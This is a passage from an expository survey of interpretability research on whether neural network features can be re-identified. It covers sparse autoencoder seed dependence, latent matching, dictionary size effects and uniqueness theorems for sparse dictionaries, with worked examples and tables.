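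In a later review, Smith wrote that he should have called the hypothesis wrong, at least when it requires every direction to have a meaning people can understand. He found the hypothesis more defensible when it leaves the meaning open, but was still sceptical of it. His arguments count mainly against the claim that a list of features could be complete, and they are compatible with a network representing many particular properties discretely.

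### The vehicle indeterminacy problem

Even if we find a pattern that represents something, we still have to decide which of its characteristics must recur for it to count as the same pattern. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* (2025), the philosopher Caitlin Mace describes this problem for brains. Suppose a neuron fires when an animal sees a certain shape. To find the same pattern the next day, or in another animal, a neuroscientist has to know whether the exact timing of the spikes matters, or only their number or average rate, and can't learn this from observing the pattern once.

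Neuroscientists usually average or smooth their recordings until the patterns match. Mace considers this reasonable research practice but denies that it proves the brain uses the smoothed pattern, because smoothing can merge patterns that differ in ways that matter. To test a better tool for detecting real representations, we would need examples that we already knew were real.

Mace also says that experiments that manipulate the brain are too imprecise to settle the matter. Experiments on neural networks can be more precise, because researchers can record and change every number, but they still have to decide which differences to ignore. Suppose a network has a direction for "about dogs", and another text produces a vector at a slight angle to it, or the same vector two layers later. The activation vectors alone don't determine whether this is the same feature.

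Mace builds on four requirements that Shea proposed in 2007 for classifying representations in neural networks. The classification should capture something about how the network performs its task, leave out the particular weights and activations, be able to apply to different networks trained on the same task, and help explain why the network gets new examples right. The last requirement counts against describing the model of eggs and cubes with one feature per picture, because such features explain nothing about a new picture. But the requirements don't determine how much detail to leave out.

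### Three identity criteria

Someone who claims to have found the same feature twice might mean that the two features represent the same property, lie along the same direction, or play the same causal role, with the same effects on later layers and the output. Two features can meet one of these criteria and fail another. The table describes four imaginary image classifiers, each with a hidden layer of two units.

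| Network | Property represented | Direction | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | dogs | first unit | raises the score for "dog" |
| J | dogs | second unit | raises the score for "dog" |
| K | dogs | first unit | none |
| L | grass | first unit | raises the score for "dog" |

Unlike H, each of the other networks fails exactly one criterion. J differs only in direction, and reordering its units would remove the difference. In K, training has given the first unit an outgoing weight of zero, so the network classifies dogs without using that unit. L might result from training on photographs in which every dog stands on grass and nothing else does. The first units of H and L could have identical values on those photographs, and only a new photograph, such as one of a dog on a sofa, would show that they represent different properties.

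The criterion that matters depends on what the researcher wants to do. Reading the first unit detects dogs well in H and K, but in L it misses the dog on the sofa. Setting that unit to zero lowers the score for "dog" in H and L but has no effect in K.

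## Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features twice

Nobody knows in advance which directions in a language model's activation space are features, and there are too many candidates to check by hand. Researchers often look for them by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list. If the language model has a fixed set of features and the SAE recovers it, a second SAE trained on the same model should recover the same set.

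### How a sparse autoencoder works

The list of directions is the SAE's dictionary, and each entry in it is a latent. The SAE processes an activation vector **h** in three steps:

1. The encoder multiplies **h** by a matrix of weights and adds constants, which gives one number for each latent.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of these numbers to zero. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k largest.
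3. The decoder multiplies each latent's remaining value by that latent's direction, then adds up the results and a constant vector.

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{TopK}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2$$

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. Older SAEs use relu instead of TopK, and their loss includes a penalty on the sum of the latents' values, which pushes most latents to zero.

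The text that scored 2 for "about dogs" and 1 for "in French" had the activation vector (2.6, 0.8). Suppose an SAE with three latents and no constants has learned these weights:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Number from the encoder | Direction in the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, −0.75) | 2 | (1, 0) |
| French | (0, 1.25) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| cookery | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.92 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

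If k is 2, the SAE keeps the values for dogs and French, and the decoder reconstructs (2.6, 0.8) exactly. If k is 1, it keeps only the value for dogs and outputs (2, 0), so the loss is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

Latents have no labels after training, so researchers usually label one by showing a language model some texts that activate it and asking for a short explanation. They then score the explanation by how well a language model can use it to predict which other texts activate the latent.

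An SAE produces a dictionary of directions for any network it is applied to. The method assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so the existence of a dictionary is not evidence for that hypothesis.

### Matching latents from two runs

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so researchers match latents across SAEs by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, usually requiring at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less). Chance rarely produces such a match, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Matched latents can still differ, though, since their directions may be up to about 45 degrees apart.

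The simplest rule pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several latents can have the same partner. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) instead uses the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every latent its own partner and maximises the average similarity. Suppose latent A1 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.75 with B1 and B2, and latent A2 has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 with them. Both are nearest to B1, but the algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.75 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1.

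Paulo and Belrose did this matching twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings produced the same pair and both similarities were at least 0.7. According to an earlier version of the work on EleutherAI's blog, this threshold excluded over 99% of the latents that the two matchings paired differently. Using nearest neighbours instead of unique partners made little difference to the results, but studies also differ in whether they check the encoder. Because of these differences, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which proposes a way to train more consistent SAEs, reports both looser and stricter measures.

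None of these measures tests whether two latents have the same effect on the network's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs also pass such a test. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

Experiments on seed dependence train two SAEs on the same language model, changing only the SAE's starting weights. Both SAEs receive the same activation vectors, often in the same order, so any difference between their dictionaries must come from the SAEs. These experiments therefore test the reliability of SAEs. They bear on premise 3, which is about separately trained language models, only by showing how far SAEs can be trusted as evidence.

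### Large and small dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. For SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, 42% were shared. The blog version gave 53% for what appears to be the same comparison, so the exact number is uncertain.

Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

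Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given its explanation could predict its activity with 86.5% accuracy. The algorithm paired it with a latent in the other SAE that responded to fragments inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of 0.10. Someone who had trained only the other SAE might never have discovered this distinction.

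At the other extreme, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained SAEs with just 15 latents. They wanted a short list of the kinds of reasoning step a model takes, such as checking an intermediate result, so they averaged the activation vectors within each sentence before training. Across five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 latents (93.3%) matched, with a mean similarity of 0.886.

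This high figure is compatible with the low ones, because large differences between sentences can be stable even when finer ones are not. A dictionary with 15 latents can record only the largest ones, and it works more like sorting sentences into groups than like listing a model's features.

Overlap also fell as dictionaries grew in Paulo and Belrose's experiments on Pythia-160M. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports a similar decline, from 91.8% with 512 latents to 54.5% with 32,768. But later experiments on other models and layers showed that the trend is not universal. Overlap also fell when more latents could be active at once, and rose with longer training.

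The lowest published match rates are hard to reconcile with the rest. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that between 1.1% and 3.9% of latents matched, counting two latents as a match if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their similarity was at least 0.7. This rule is not obviously stricter than Paulo and Belrose's, so the difference probably comes from the SAEs or the models.

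Shared starting weights can also make SAEs look more consistent than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind researchers that every SAE in the company's public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect this explains why another team was able to match latents across layers in that collection.

### Latents that return and latents that don't

The share of matched latents doesn't show whether the same latents recur across SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. For each latent in one reference SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7.

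On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared at least 95% of the time, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared at most 5% of the time. The remaining 38% or so fell in between.

The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and mostly responded to spelling. Typical explanations were 'the substring "Tor" at the start of words' for an unstable latent and 'the phrase "so as to" and similar constructions' for a stable one. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

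Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much the stable and unstable latents mattered by setting some of each to zero. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Removing the unstable latents still hardly affected the reconstruction, while removing the stable ones made it much worse. The same was true of GPT-2's next-token predictions when the researchers replaced its activation vectors with the damaged reconstructions.

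These are averages over ordinary text. A latent that matters a lot in one document out of a million would hardly change them, so the test doesn't show that unstable latents are safe to ignore for every purpose.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the 16,384 that reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents. It did slightly better on two of four standard tests and slightly worse on the other two. During training, some of its latents drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction and are not just noise.

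Longer training didn't remove the instability. As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then settled at about 8%. Changing the sparsity rule had a larger effect:

| Type of SAE | Latents active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu with a penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
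| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Variance explained measures how well an SAE reconstructs the activations, with 1 for a perfect reconstruction. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of k. In this table, the more stable types of SAE reconstruct less well, but the trade-off isn't strict. With more active latents, JumpReLU matched a TopK SAE's variance explained of 0.902, and 60.2% of its latents were stable, compared with 49.9% for the TopK SAE.

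All these SAEs were trained on the same layer of GPT-2, so the stable share can rise from about half to four fifths without any change in the model. A low share therefore does not measure how few discrete features a model has.

Larger dictionaries were not always less stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

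### The same plane with different directions

When a latent fails to reappear, the second SAE might have missed what it recorded, or might have recorded the same thing with different latents. Suppose part of an activation space is a plane, and an SAE covers it with the three directions from the earlier example of superposition:

$$a_1=(1,\,0),\quad a_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\quad a_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

Another SAE, trained from a different seed, learns the same three directions turned by 60 degrees:

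$$b_1=(0.5,\,0.87),\quad b_2=(-1,\,0),\quad b_3=(0.5,\,-0.87)$$

Each dictionary can reconstruct every vector in the plane exactly with at most two active latents. For example, (1, 0) is a₁ in the first dictionary and b₁ + b₃ in the second, while (0.5, 0.87) is a₁ + a₂ in the first and b₁ in the second. Yet the highest cosine similarity between any a and any b is 0.5, so no latent has a match. Although b₂ is opposite to a₁, a latent's value can't be negative, so b₂ can't replace a₁. A researcher who counted matches would conclude that the SAEs had nothing in common, even though they represent the same plane equally well.

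If most vectors lay along a₁, a₂ or a₃, the sparsity rule would favour the first dictionary, because it would usually need one active latent where the second needed two. If the vectors are spread evenly around the plane, neither dictionary has an advantage.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents of one SAE occupied roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, while an equal number of stable latents occupied about 620. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also accounted well for those of another. The comparison with a plane is limited, however, because any two 500-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space share at least 232 dimensions.

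Their experiment with artificial data gives clearer evidence of what can happen. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 pointing in all directions and 20 confined to one plane. They then built each activation vector by adding eight of these features. The SAEs found the 80 features nearly every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true features poorly, though the SAEs still recovered much of the plane.

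The 20 features in the plane were discrete by construction, but the SAEs still failed to identify them individually. Unstable latents therefore don't prove that a network lacks discrete features. Gerasimov and colleagues note that their experiment shows one way instability can arise, and that unstable latents in real models may have other causes.

In other cases there may be no separate directions to find. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied properties that Llama 3.1 8B represents along curves and surfaces, such as days of the week, years, temperatures and colours. They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent such a curve. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the curve, as two perpendicular directions span the plane of a circle. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve.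 In dilution, many latents overlap and no small group is enough.

Five types of SAE mostly showed dilution. For example, no single latent represented the year. Some latents responded to its last digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that seed dependence is expected here, because a curve can be divided into stretches in many equally good ways, just as a circle can be cut into seven arcs starting from any point. They recommend interpreting groups of latents rather than individual ones. They found the groups by checking which latents tended to be active together or to exclude one another. This recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, while comparing the latents' directions did not separate the groups clearly. The method is still unreliable, because many latents respond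 to several things at once.

If this is right, the feature that reappears is the curve or the plane, and the latents are only a way of describing it. A researcher could find "day of the week" in every run without finding the same latent for Tuesday. Features would then be re-identifiable, but at a coarser level than single directions.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even if the seed had no effect, researchers would still have to choose a dictionary size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ask whether any size gives the right list of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

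To test whether a smaller SAE was complete, researchers added latents to it from a larger one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and adding the latent counted it twice. In an SAE with 1,536 latents trained on GPT-2, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. One of them responded to "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, which showed that it was incomplete.

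Larger dictionaries also divide single features from smaller ones into several, which researchers call feature splitting. In one example, a smaller SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded characters.

Latents can also combine features, as Smith feared when he warned that a method could list every pairing of colour and shape as a separate feature. The sparsity rule encourages this, because a blue square can then be represented with one latent instead of two, one for blue and one for squares. Finding a latent for blue squares is therefore weak evidence that the network has a feature for them.

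Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE described the first's 49,152 latents with a dictionary of 2,304 entries, using about four entries for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany and astronomy, but also for electricity and words beginning with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given explanations of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

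This is good evidence that many latents are not atomic. But the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may include something its parts leave out. And even if a direction can be broken down this way, the network may not build it up the same way.

Absorption occurs when a specific latent activates in place of a more general one. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from earlier work in which an SAE has a latent for words that start with L and another for "lion". When the text contains "lion", the specific latent activates and the general one may stay at zero, so the general latent has exceptions that its label doesn't mention. If these exceptions differed between seeds, absorption could explain some of the instability. Paulo and Belrose doubt that it is the main cause, because earlier studies found that absorption gets worse with longer training,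 whereas the overlap between seeds improves.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size is correct and that researchers should choose one to suit the task. Size and seed have separate effects. Among their SAEs, which used ReLU, 94% of latents had a counterpart in another SAE of the same size.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a clear explanation for a latent indicates a feature that the language model has learned, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. They then had a language model explain a sample of latents and scored the explanations.

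In many settings, the random copies scored close to the trained models, especially among the larger models. In a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random vector, the scores were near chance. This suggests that the random copies scored well because a random network still gives a word like "dog" a similar vector each time it appears, so an SAE can find a latent that "the word dog" explains very well.

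Latents from the random copies tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens in every layer, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues accept that some latents reflect what a model has learned, but argue that a high average score can't show that they do.

Reproducibility distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than explanation scores do. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2 and found that the share of stable latents collapsed, although the latents' explanations could still score highly. The stable latents of the trained GPT-2 must therefore depend partly on its training, and can't come only from the text or the tendencies of the SAE. This is the strongest evidence from SAEs that a language model contains structure that can be found more than once.

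### Separately trained language models

Some researchers have used SAEs to compare the features of different language models, the subject of premise 3. One tool is the crosscoder, a kind of SAE that learns one list of latents for two models together. Each latent has a direction in each model. If its direction in one model is close to zero, researchers treat the latent as exclusive to the other model.

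*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) used a crosscoder to compare a dense language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its components for each token. It found 18,940 shared latents and 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model. But the method is biased towards shared latents because training rewards latents that help reconstruct both models at once, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out. *Sparse Crosscoders* also concludes that the standard method overestimates what very different models share.

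*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) has a similar difficulty, because its adapters are meant to make models comparable and so produce some of the agreement it reports. The adapters convert the activations of several language models into a common space, where one SAE is trained without information about which model each vector came from. When two models processed the same input, about 24 of the 32 active latents were the same. The result was equally good for OLMo, a model not used in training the SAE, and one latent responded to nationalities in every model.

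Comparing separate dictionaries avoids this problem. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared SAE features from a transformer and from Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, and found most of them similar. If so, a shared architecture can't fully explain why language models have features in common.

The most direct test of premise 3 is to compare models that differ only in their random seed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) did this with small two-layer transformers and with Pythia-70m. An SAE trained on one model failed badly on the activations of another. But after a single rotation of the activation space, computed from one batch of text, the SAE explained almost as much of the variance in the two-layer models as it did in its original model, and between 85% and 99% of the variance inside Pythia-70m.

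We should expect this result if the models arrange much the same structure along different axes, since a transformer's residual stream has no fixed axes. It is also stronger evidence of shared structure than matching distances would be, because the SAE has to rebuild each of the other model's vectors from a few of its own directions. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks trained on the same data share nothing that marks a property.

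Successful reconstruction can't establish the paper's conclusion that SAE dictionaries are universal up to rotation. In the example of the plane, two dictionaries with no matching latents both reconstructed every vector perfectly. So if an SAE works in a second model after a rotation, its directions are one good way to describe both models, but another set of directions might describe them just as well.

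## When a set of features is provably unique

The plane in the earlier example had two equally good dictionaries because its vectors could point anywhere. If each input activated exactly one of the three features, every vector would lie along one of three directions, and any dictionary that represented each vector with a single entry would have to contain those three directions. So whether a network has one correct list of features depends on how many features are active at once and which combinations occur.

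### Sparse data with only one dictionary

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general version of this. Suppose each vector in a dataset is a weighted sum of at most k directions from a dictionary of m. Their main requirement, the spark condition, is that two different weighted sums of at most k directions never produce the same vector. The three directions in the plane fail this condition for k = 2, because the sum of the first two is the third one reversed. If the condition holds and the dataset has enough examples of every combination of k directions, then any other dictionary of m directions that reproduces the data using at most k per vector is the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its directions. An earlier theorem by Michal Aharon and colleagues also required the other dictionary to satisfy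 the spark condition, but Hillar and Sommer showed that this is unnecessary.

If the examples are drawn randomly, k + 1 for each combination of active directions are enough. A dictionary of 100 directions with two active at a time has 4,950 combinations, so 14,850 examples suffice. An SAE with 131,072 latents, 128 of them active, has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ combinations, so nobody could check such a condition for a language model, although Hillar and Sommer point to experiments that needed less data than their bound. They left open what happens with noisy data and whether a learning algorithm would find the unique dictionary.

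A unique dictionary can still be hard to interpret. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that compressed small patches of photographs by mixing their pixels at random. The entries of a dictionary trained on the compressed patches looked like noise, so someone judging them by appearance would have rejected a correct dictionary. When the researchers compared each entry's activity with the original photographs, they recovered the edge-like patterns found in a dictionary for uncompressed photographs.

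### Why activations might have a sparse dictionary

These theorems start from data that already has a sparse dictionary. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue in three steps that the activations of trained networks do have one and that researchers can find it:

1. Hidden variables, such as whether a scene contains an elephant, generate the network's inputs. Under certain assumptions, a classifier that reaches the lowest possible training loss represents these variables up to a linear transformation.
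2. Only a few of the variables are active in any one input, so sparse coding can recover them even if the network has fewer dimensions than there are variables.
3. Nobody has a list of the true variables to compare with the result, so researchers instead measure how interpretable the recovered entries are, on the assumption that mixtures of variables are harder to interpret.

As an illustration, Klindt and colleagues added a vision model's vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the model's vector for a picture of both.

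The theorem behind step 1 assumes that the network has exactly as many dimensions as there are hidden variables, but step 2 is needed only when the network has fewer. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the two steps don't yet fit together. They also give an example that weakens step 3. In a common test of interpretability, people pick the odd one out in a list of words. In "apple, orange, android", the answer is "android" if the list is about fruit and "orange" if it is about operating systems, so a score can depend on which context the person has in mind.

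Even if a unique code exists, an SAE may miss it. Full sparse coding searches for the best combination of dictionary entries for each vector, which is very slow for large dictionaries. An SAE's encoder instead estimates all the values in one step, and Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that this is too simple to achieve the best possible recovery. They suggest this may be why SAEs trained from different seeds learn different latents. If so, there could still be a single correct list of features, but disagreement between SAEs would be only weak evidence against one, so a useful theory has to predict which latents will agree.

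### The atomic theory

Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg try to provide one in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They begin with a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. They postulate that a model's vector for every text is exactly the sum of M fixed directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. No value is negative, and at most K are above zero for any one text. M, the total number of features, is called the dictionary size, and K, the largest number needed for any one text, is called the description length. The directions must also be different enough that no combination of up to 2K of them nearly cancels out, which makes it possible to recover the values from the vector. Peng and colleagues call these features atomic.

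Hillar and Sommer compared dictionaries with the same size and the same number of active entries. Peng and colleagues let both vary, and need a condition they call richness. For every choice of K features, there must be texts that activate those features and no others, in enough different proportions. If K is 2 and texts about trees and sidewalks always mention both equally, their vectors lie along one line in the plane of the two directions, and richness fails. Given the postulate and richness, they prove three things about any rival dictionary that also reproduces every vector exactly:

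- Its description length is at least K.
- If its size is M and its description length is K, it is the same dictionary in a different order.
- If it has fewer than M entries, it needs at least 2K of them for some text.

Suppose the true dictionary has a million entries (M) and never uses more than 32 (K) for any text. A rival dictionary with 999,999 entries would need at least 64 for some text. To prove this, Peng and colleagues link each atomic direction to the rival entries needed to build it. If the rival always used fewer than 2K entries, each atomic direction could be paired with a different rival entry, so the rival would have at least M entries. The researchers used AI to complete the proofs and published versions formalised in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.

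Larger savings cost much more. For almost every set of atomic directions in d dimensions, a rival of size M′, itself larger than d, has a description length K′ of at least

$$K' \ge 1 + (d-1)\,\frac{M-M'}{M}$$

With 3,072 dimensions, a rival that was 10% smaller would need more than 300 entries for some text.

They explain the intuition with a person who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. The person could save effort by inventing the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, the person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", and would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The person would then have as many words as someone who used "tree" and "sidewalk", but a longer description of a lone tree. Describing a sidewalk without a tree would require a negative amount of "nosidewalk", which the postulate doesn't allow.

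The theorem shows that the atomic dictionary is the most economical one, but other dictionaries can still be exact. Suppose we replace the direction for "tree" with one tilted slightly away from "sidewalk", and the direction for "sidewalk" with one tilted slightly away from "tree". A text about trees alone now needs both entries. If the directions are different enough, this dictionary still reproduces every vector with the same number of entries in total and at most one extra entry per text. The theorem rules it out only because it is less economical. To conclude that the network itself uses the atomic features, we therefore need a further reason to believe that it computes with the most economical description.

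### What a limited dictionary should recover

Real SAEs reproduce activations only approximately, and nobody knows M or K. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, the recovery principle, for dictionaries that are too small. Let pᵢ be the share of training texts that activate feature i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features less common than the m most common. A dictionary with m entries and the right description length approximately recovers feature i if its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible and

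$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant C that does not depend on m or M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, and the guarantee extends to rarer features. The theorem also requires that every feature sometimes occurs without each of the others.

The guarantee is weak. If the second most common feature is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth as common, and so on, the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to the square root of m. For m = 131,072 latents, the square root is about 362, but the constant of proportionality is unknown. In simulations, Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than the guarantee covers.

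The recovery principle leads to three predictions. Many latents in a small SAE should have counterparts in every larger one. Two SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both sets of texts. And a large enough SAE should have latents for both a general property and its special cases, even if a medium-sized one has lost the general latent by splitting it.

### Tests on two embedding models

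To test these predictions, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on about 90 million vectors from each of two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents, with 32 active at a time in the smallest and 128 in the largest. The team matched latents by direction, with the usual threshold of 0.7.

In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in each of the five larger SAEs when compared by direction. When Peng and colleagues instead compared which texts activated the latents, and how strongly, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. In the larger SAEs, the latents that persisted also tended to be the more common ones, as the theory predicts.

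They also trained three of the Gemini SAEs again from a different seed:

| Latents | Matched in the SAE from another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

The last column is a harder test for the smallest SAE, which was compared with eight larger SAEs, than for the largest in the table, which was compared with two. In the first row, at least 167 of the 512 latents reappeared with a new seed but not in every larger SAE. On the atomic theory, these are probably mixtures useful to any SAE of that size, so a latent can reappear in repeated training without being a basic feature.

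The fall to 54.5% is consistent with the theory, because the guarantee covers only the most common features and a larger dictionary contains more rare ones. But 40% or 70% would also have been consistent, since the theory's constants are unknown. The simulations provide a rough standard. In data built from 4,096 known features, with the SAE set to the correct description length, an average of between 93.6% and 96.1% of latents had a match in every larger SAE by their pattern of activity, even with a stricter threshold of 0.8. The SAEs trained on real data fell well short of this. Real data may be harder to learn from, or many of the latents may not correspond to atomic features.

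To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different collections of text. In one pair, one collection contained only datasets built from Wikipedia and the other contained none. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched, depending on the pair. They ran the same comparison with principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of those directions matched, and the median was 1%. Similar text therefore can't fully explain the overlap between SAEs. Principal components are an easy baseline to beat, though, because a change in how often topics occur can rotate many of them at once.

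The third prediction is the most distinctive, because researchers usually expect latents to become more specific as SAEs grow. Suppose pictures of cats activate the features "pet" and "cat", and pictures of dogs activate "pet" and "dog". The best dictionary depends on how many entries are available:

| Entries | What the entries stand for | Is any entry active for both animals? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mostly "pet", with some "cat" and "dog" | yes |
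| 2 | "pet" plus "cat"; "pet" plus "dog" | no |
| 3 | "pet"; "cat"; "dog" | yes |

Peng and colleagues use the word "molecule" for a mixture like "pet" plus "cat". They found the same sequence in Gemini's latents for the first letters of words. In the SAE with 512 latents, the best latent for words beginning with "a" detected between 88% and 100% of the words in each of the groups beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best one still detected every "ah" word but only 24% of "ab" words, and separate latents covered "ab", "ap" and "as". With 131,072 latents, one latent again detected at least 93% of each group, and each of the four pairs of letters also had its own latent.

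However, the larger SAEs also had more latents active at once. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same 128 active latents as the largest, the general latent for "a" no longer disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. This fits the theory, which requires the right description length, but it weakens the evidence that size alone brings general features back.

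They also tested cities grouped by country and continent, and organisms grouped from kingdom down to genus. For each group, they chose the latent that detected it best in half of the examples and scored that latent on the other half. At every level, the average score was highest for dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents. But a larger dictionary offers more latents to choose from, so we might expect some improvement even without atomic features.

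### Where the assumptions fail

The postulate requires every vector to be an exact sum of at most K features, but a long article may need far more features than a single word. Researchers also have to guess K, and their guess affects which features they find. For Gemini, two SAEs with 4,096 latents, one with 32 active and the other with 128, shared 72.0% of their latents. SAEs with 32,768 latents and either 64 or 128 active shared 50.3%. Without an independent way to find K, a researcher can't tell which of two partly different dictionaries is closer to the atomic one.

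Richness is an even stronger condition, since it requires texts for every possible choice of K features. No text can be both one word long and more than a thousand words long, so richness fails if both of these are features. The recovery principle requires only that each of two features sometimes occur without the other, but no dictionary can separate two features that always occur together.

Many properties imply others, as being about dogs implies being about animals. Peng and colleagues prove a version of the recovery principle for this case, but it guarantees less. Suppose the direction for "animal" is (1, 0) and the direction for "dog" is (0, 1), and a text has the values 2 and 1. Leaving aside the rule that directions have length 1, we can describe it in two ways:

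$$2\,(1,0) + 1\,(0,1) = (2,1) = 3\,(1,0) + 1\,(-1,1)$$

If every text that activates "dog" also activates "animal", we can use (−1, 1) as the dog direction throughout and raise the animal value to compensate. The dog latent is active for the same texts in both versions. So even if the theory is right, the data determine which texts activate the dog feature but not its direction. We can therefore detect texts about dogs, but we don't know which direction to add to a vector when we want to add "dog".

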